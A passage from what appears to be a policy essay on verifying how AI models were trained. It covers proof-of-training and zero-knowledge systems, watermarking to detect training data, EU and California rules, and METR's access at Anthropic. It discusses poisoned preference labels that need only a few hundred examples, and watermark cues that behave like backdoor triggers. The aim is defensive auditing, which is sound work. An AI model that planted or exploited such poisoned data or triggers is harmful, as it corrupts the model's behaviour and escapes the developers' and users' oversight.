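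One approach is to repeat part of the training. In 2023 Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed a protocol of this kind, which they called proof of training data. The developer commits in advance to its data, code and random choices, and saves the weights at regular intervals. The auditor picks some of the intervals, repeats the training between one set of saved weights and the next, and checks that the results match closely. (An exact match is unlikely, because different chips round numbers differently.)

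Repeating a sample of intervals catches large lies more reliably than small ones. Suppose a run has 1,000 intervals and the auditor repeats 60 of them. If the developer lied about 50, the auditor has a 96% chance of picking at least one of them. If it lied about only one, the chance is 6%. In a run on a million examples, one interval holds 1,000, which is more than the few hundred that some attacks need.

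Repeating the training also requires showing the auditor the weights and the data. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by letting the developer prove a statement about hidden data without revealing the data. The most thorough version would prove that the developer carried out every step of training correctly. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier system, Kaizen, that did this for an image-recognition network, but calls the approach impractical for large language models.

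*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) makes the problem smaller by training only a small add-on to a public model. The trainer uses a Merkle tree to commit to a dataset, then proves that each step drew its examples from that dataset and updated the add-on by the declared rules. Of these systems, this one comes closest to proving that a label was used in a training run. However, commercial developers start from private weights and may train all of them. The paper also contains long passages on unrelated subjects such as Wi-Fi sensing, so it would help if another group confirmed its figures.

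Liang and colleagues' own system proves how the finished model performs, not how it was trained. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test questions, so it can't tailor the model to the questions. It then proves what score those weights achieve. The law firm's auditor could use contracts that name the arbitration centre to confirm that the repaired model gives the warning, but an auditor who didn't suspect the centre's name would have no reason to choose those contracts. Because the proof applies to a copy of the model with its weights rounded to integers, somebody would also have to check that the copy behaves like the original.

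The remaining link is between the weights and the answers that customers receive. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype that lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that this model produced a given answer. The table includes the test figures from Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

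| System | What it proves | Model tested | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | The developer carried out each training step correctly | VGG-11, an image-recognition network | About 15 minutes per step |
| Akgül and colleagues | An add-on came from a committed dataset | A small add-on to a language model | 16.8–31.2 seconds per step; under 0.2 seconds to check |
| Liang and colleagues | A committed model achieves a given score | Up to 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds for the main operations; under 0.5 seconds to check |
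| FlashProve | A committed model produced an answer | 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion active at a time | About 9 seconds for 1,024 tokens; about 17 seconds to check |

At these speeds, proving a run of 5,000 steps would take 52 days with Kaizen and 23 to 43 hours with Akgül and colleagues' method. Liang and colleagues timed the network's main operations separately, so a complete proof would presumably take longer than the times they report.

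FlashProve handles by far the largest model, but it needs about 72 times as much GPU time as answering a request normally, and 94 times under the heaviest load tested. A provider could reduce this by proving only a random sample of answers, as long as it couldn't tell in advance which ones the auditor would pick. Proving one answer in 1,000 would add only about 7% to the GPU time. FlashProve comes with no guarantee that its paper, formally verified protocol and working code all match, so somebody would have to check that by hand.

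None of these tests traces a preference label through a reward model and PPO into a commercial-scale assistant. For now, a developer that wants to prove its training history to a sceptic has to give the sceptic access to its training pipeline.

### When the developer won't cooperate

A vendor or regulator who suspects that a model was trained on certain data may have only the model's answers to examine. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (Li, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to mark documents in advance with invisible characters. Each mark has a cue and a reply, and a model trained on the documents will sometimes produce the reply when given the cue. The documents' owner also tests unused marks to see how often a match occurs by chance.

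The method detected marked documents 96.7% of the time with no false alarms on two models with 7 billion parameters. A labelling vendor could mark the example answers its experts write, but an annotator who only chooses between two answers contributes no text to mark.

The marks resemble a backdoor, since a secret cue brings out a planted response. Clarke and colleagues' work suggests that the marks might also become an accidental trigger. A careful developer might remove them for that reason alone, and Li and colleagues don't claim that they would survive deliberate removal.

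The usual test for unmarked data assumes that a model predicts text it was trained on better than other text. In *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on paraphrased doctor-patient conversations, then tested it with the originals and with synthetic conversations it had never seen. The test wrongly identified the synthetic conversations as the training data. Their own method, which compares the wording and meaning of many of the model's answers with the whole dataset, still worked after paraphrasing. It can show that a model learned from a large collection, but it would probably be little help in finding 285 labels among 120,000.

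### What laws and official guidance ask for

None of the main rules requires a developer to be able to answer all five questions. The EU's AI Act comes closest. It requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to publish a summary of their training content and to keep more detailed documentation, which covers where the data came from and how they selected and filtered it. The public sees only the summary, but the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can request the documentation.

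Companies can sign the Act's code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. On its documentation form, they describe the methods and resources used to annotate data. They might name their vendors there, but the form doesn't require a record of each label. For the most capable models, signatories also agree to check their training data for signs of tampering, although the code doesn't prescribe how. The code's background checks apply only to people who could access unreleased model weights, which excludes most annotators.

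California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, focuses on the finished weights. Large developers must publish a safety framework that includes how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or theft. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state. Poisoned labels change the weights through the developer's own authorised training, so neither duty is likely to cover such an attack. Large developers must disclose how far they involved outside evaluators, but they don't have to involve any. A separate California law, AB 2013, requires a public summary of training datasets, including their sources or owners and the types of labels they contain.

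The most specific advice is voluntary. In *AI Data Security* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the NSA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain recommend keeping a signed record of where data came from, in a log that users can add to but not rewrite. They also recommend hashing stored data and signing each revision. In its 2024 guidance on developing generative AI securely, NIST asks developers to check training and fine-tuning data for poisoning and tampering before using it. A vendor and a developer that followed both documents would have most of what they need to show whether anyone had altered a label, but they might still not know who had been using the annotator's account.

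Developers' own reports mostly cover what a model can do and how dangerous it might be. Claims about labels are much easier to check than claims about risk, because two auditors looking for a particular hash in a particular manifest ought to agree on whether it is there. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is premature because companies don't make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or refute. That is a fair complaint about the risk of losing control of AI, which is Cotra's subject, but it applies much less to labels.

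### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, drew on what METR called unprecedented access to Anthropic's internal data. It examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research and was not meant to audit training data, but it is a useful example of how outside access works.

METR's access had grown over about a year. Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts of its report for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI later shared non-public information for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which had more editorial independence than earlier outside evaluations. By October, six METR employees had company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic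 Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

METR's November assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The data METR saw included measurements of pretraining, reinforcement learning and computing power, as well as test scores for internal models, according to a METR passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

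Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the assessment's findings depended on them. The assessment includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of it.

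The access revealed a discrepancy. Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version was less certain and allowed that the true figure might be above 2. METR used figures in the private version to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 on one indicator. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use that July was low, but said that those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

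An auditor of labels would need access to individual records in order to test them, whereas METR worked largely from measurements and interviews. The auditor would also need to visit the vendors, because working inside Anthropic would not give them the right to open Mercor's files.

The results could be easier to publish. An auditor could report that 40 of 10,000 sampled labels had no matching record at the vendor without revealing any prompts. If all 10,000 matched, the auditor could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.03% of the labels in the whole dataset lacked a record. In a dataset of a million, that could still be as many as 300 labels. Comparing hashes takes so little computation that the auditor could check all million labels and save sampling for slower work, such as confirming who was behind an account.

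### Secrecy, privacy and cost

Developers have real reasons to keep their data secret. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors, and that some information, including training information, is commercially sensitive. A manifest could show rivals what a developer thinks its models do badly, and show saboteurs which vendor's labels are worth falsifying. Thieves could also target the auditor. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys, which gave access to public models, and had later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive.

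These are good reasons not to publish the labels, but a developer can still keep records. It can publish a single hash of the whole dataset, which reveals nothing useful to a rival, and let an auditor inspect the rest on the developer's premises.

Agreeing on what the auditor may publish afterwards is harder. Anthropic decided what to redact from a report about itself. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the report, and suggests that Congress should obtain the full version. For labels, the auditor and developer could agree in advance on a narrower rule, under which the developer could redact the content of any label but not the number of missing or mismatched records. Comparing hashes is a very repeatable test, and EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI platform Hugging Face, considers repeatable tests and evaluators'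 expertise important alongside access.

Annotators could be harmed more directly, because a permanent record that tied every judgement to a named person would make another breach like Mercor's worse for them. One solution is for the developer to keep the labels under pseudonyms that only the vendor could link to people. An auditor would ask the vendor for names only when accounts were under suspicion, which in the law firm's case meant six people. The vendor could also delete identity documents after a few years, although a later investigation might then never identify anyone.

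The ratings of ordinary users need a lighter version of this. Anthropic could replace the user's ID on each rating with a code that stays the same for a few months, instead of just separating the rating from the ID. The training team could then count the accounts behind the ratings without learning whose they were.

Cost is a much stronger objection to cryptographic proofs of training than to signed logs. A million log records of two kilobytes each take up two gigabytes, and storing them is a negligible expense next to the million dollars or more that a million human labels cost at Lambert's prices. Staff time would cost more than storage. METR's assessment took more than 27 person-weeks at one company, and an audit of labels would also involve the vendors. Retraining a model without a suspect batch could cost far more than keeping the records, so it makes sense only to explain a specific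 fault. A developer that wants good records may also have to pay more for its labels or avoid long chains of subcontractors.

These records may be worth paying for even though there is no public case of an annotator poisoning a commercial assistant, because they also help with ordinary fraud, which certainly happens. They would help a buyer find out which subcontractor had padded its data, or which accounts kept submitting text from a chatbot. A vendor has to create the records in advance, because a hash taken after a break-in can't show what the label was before.
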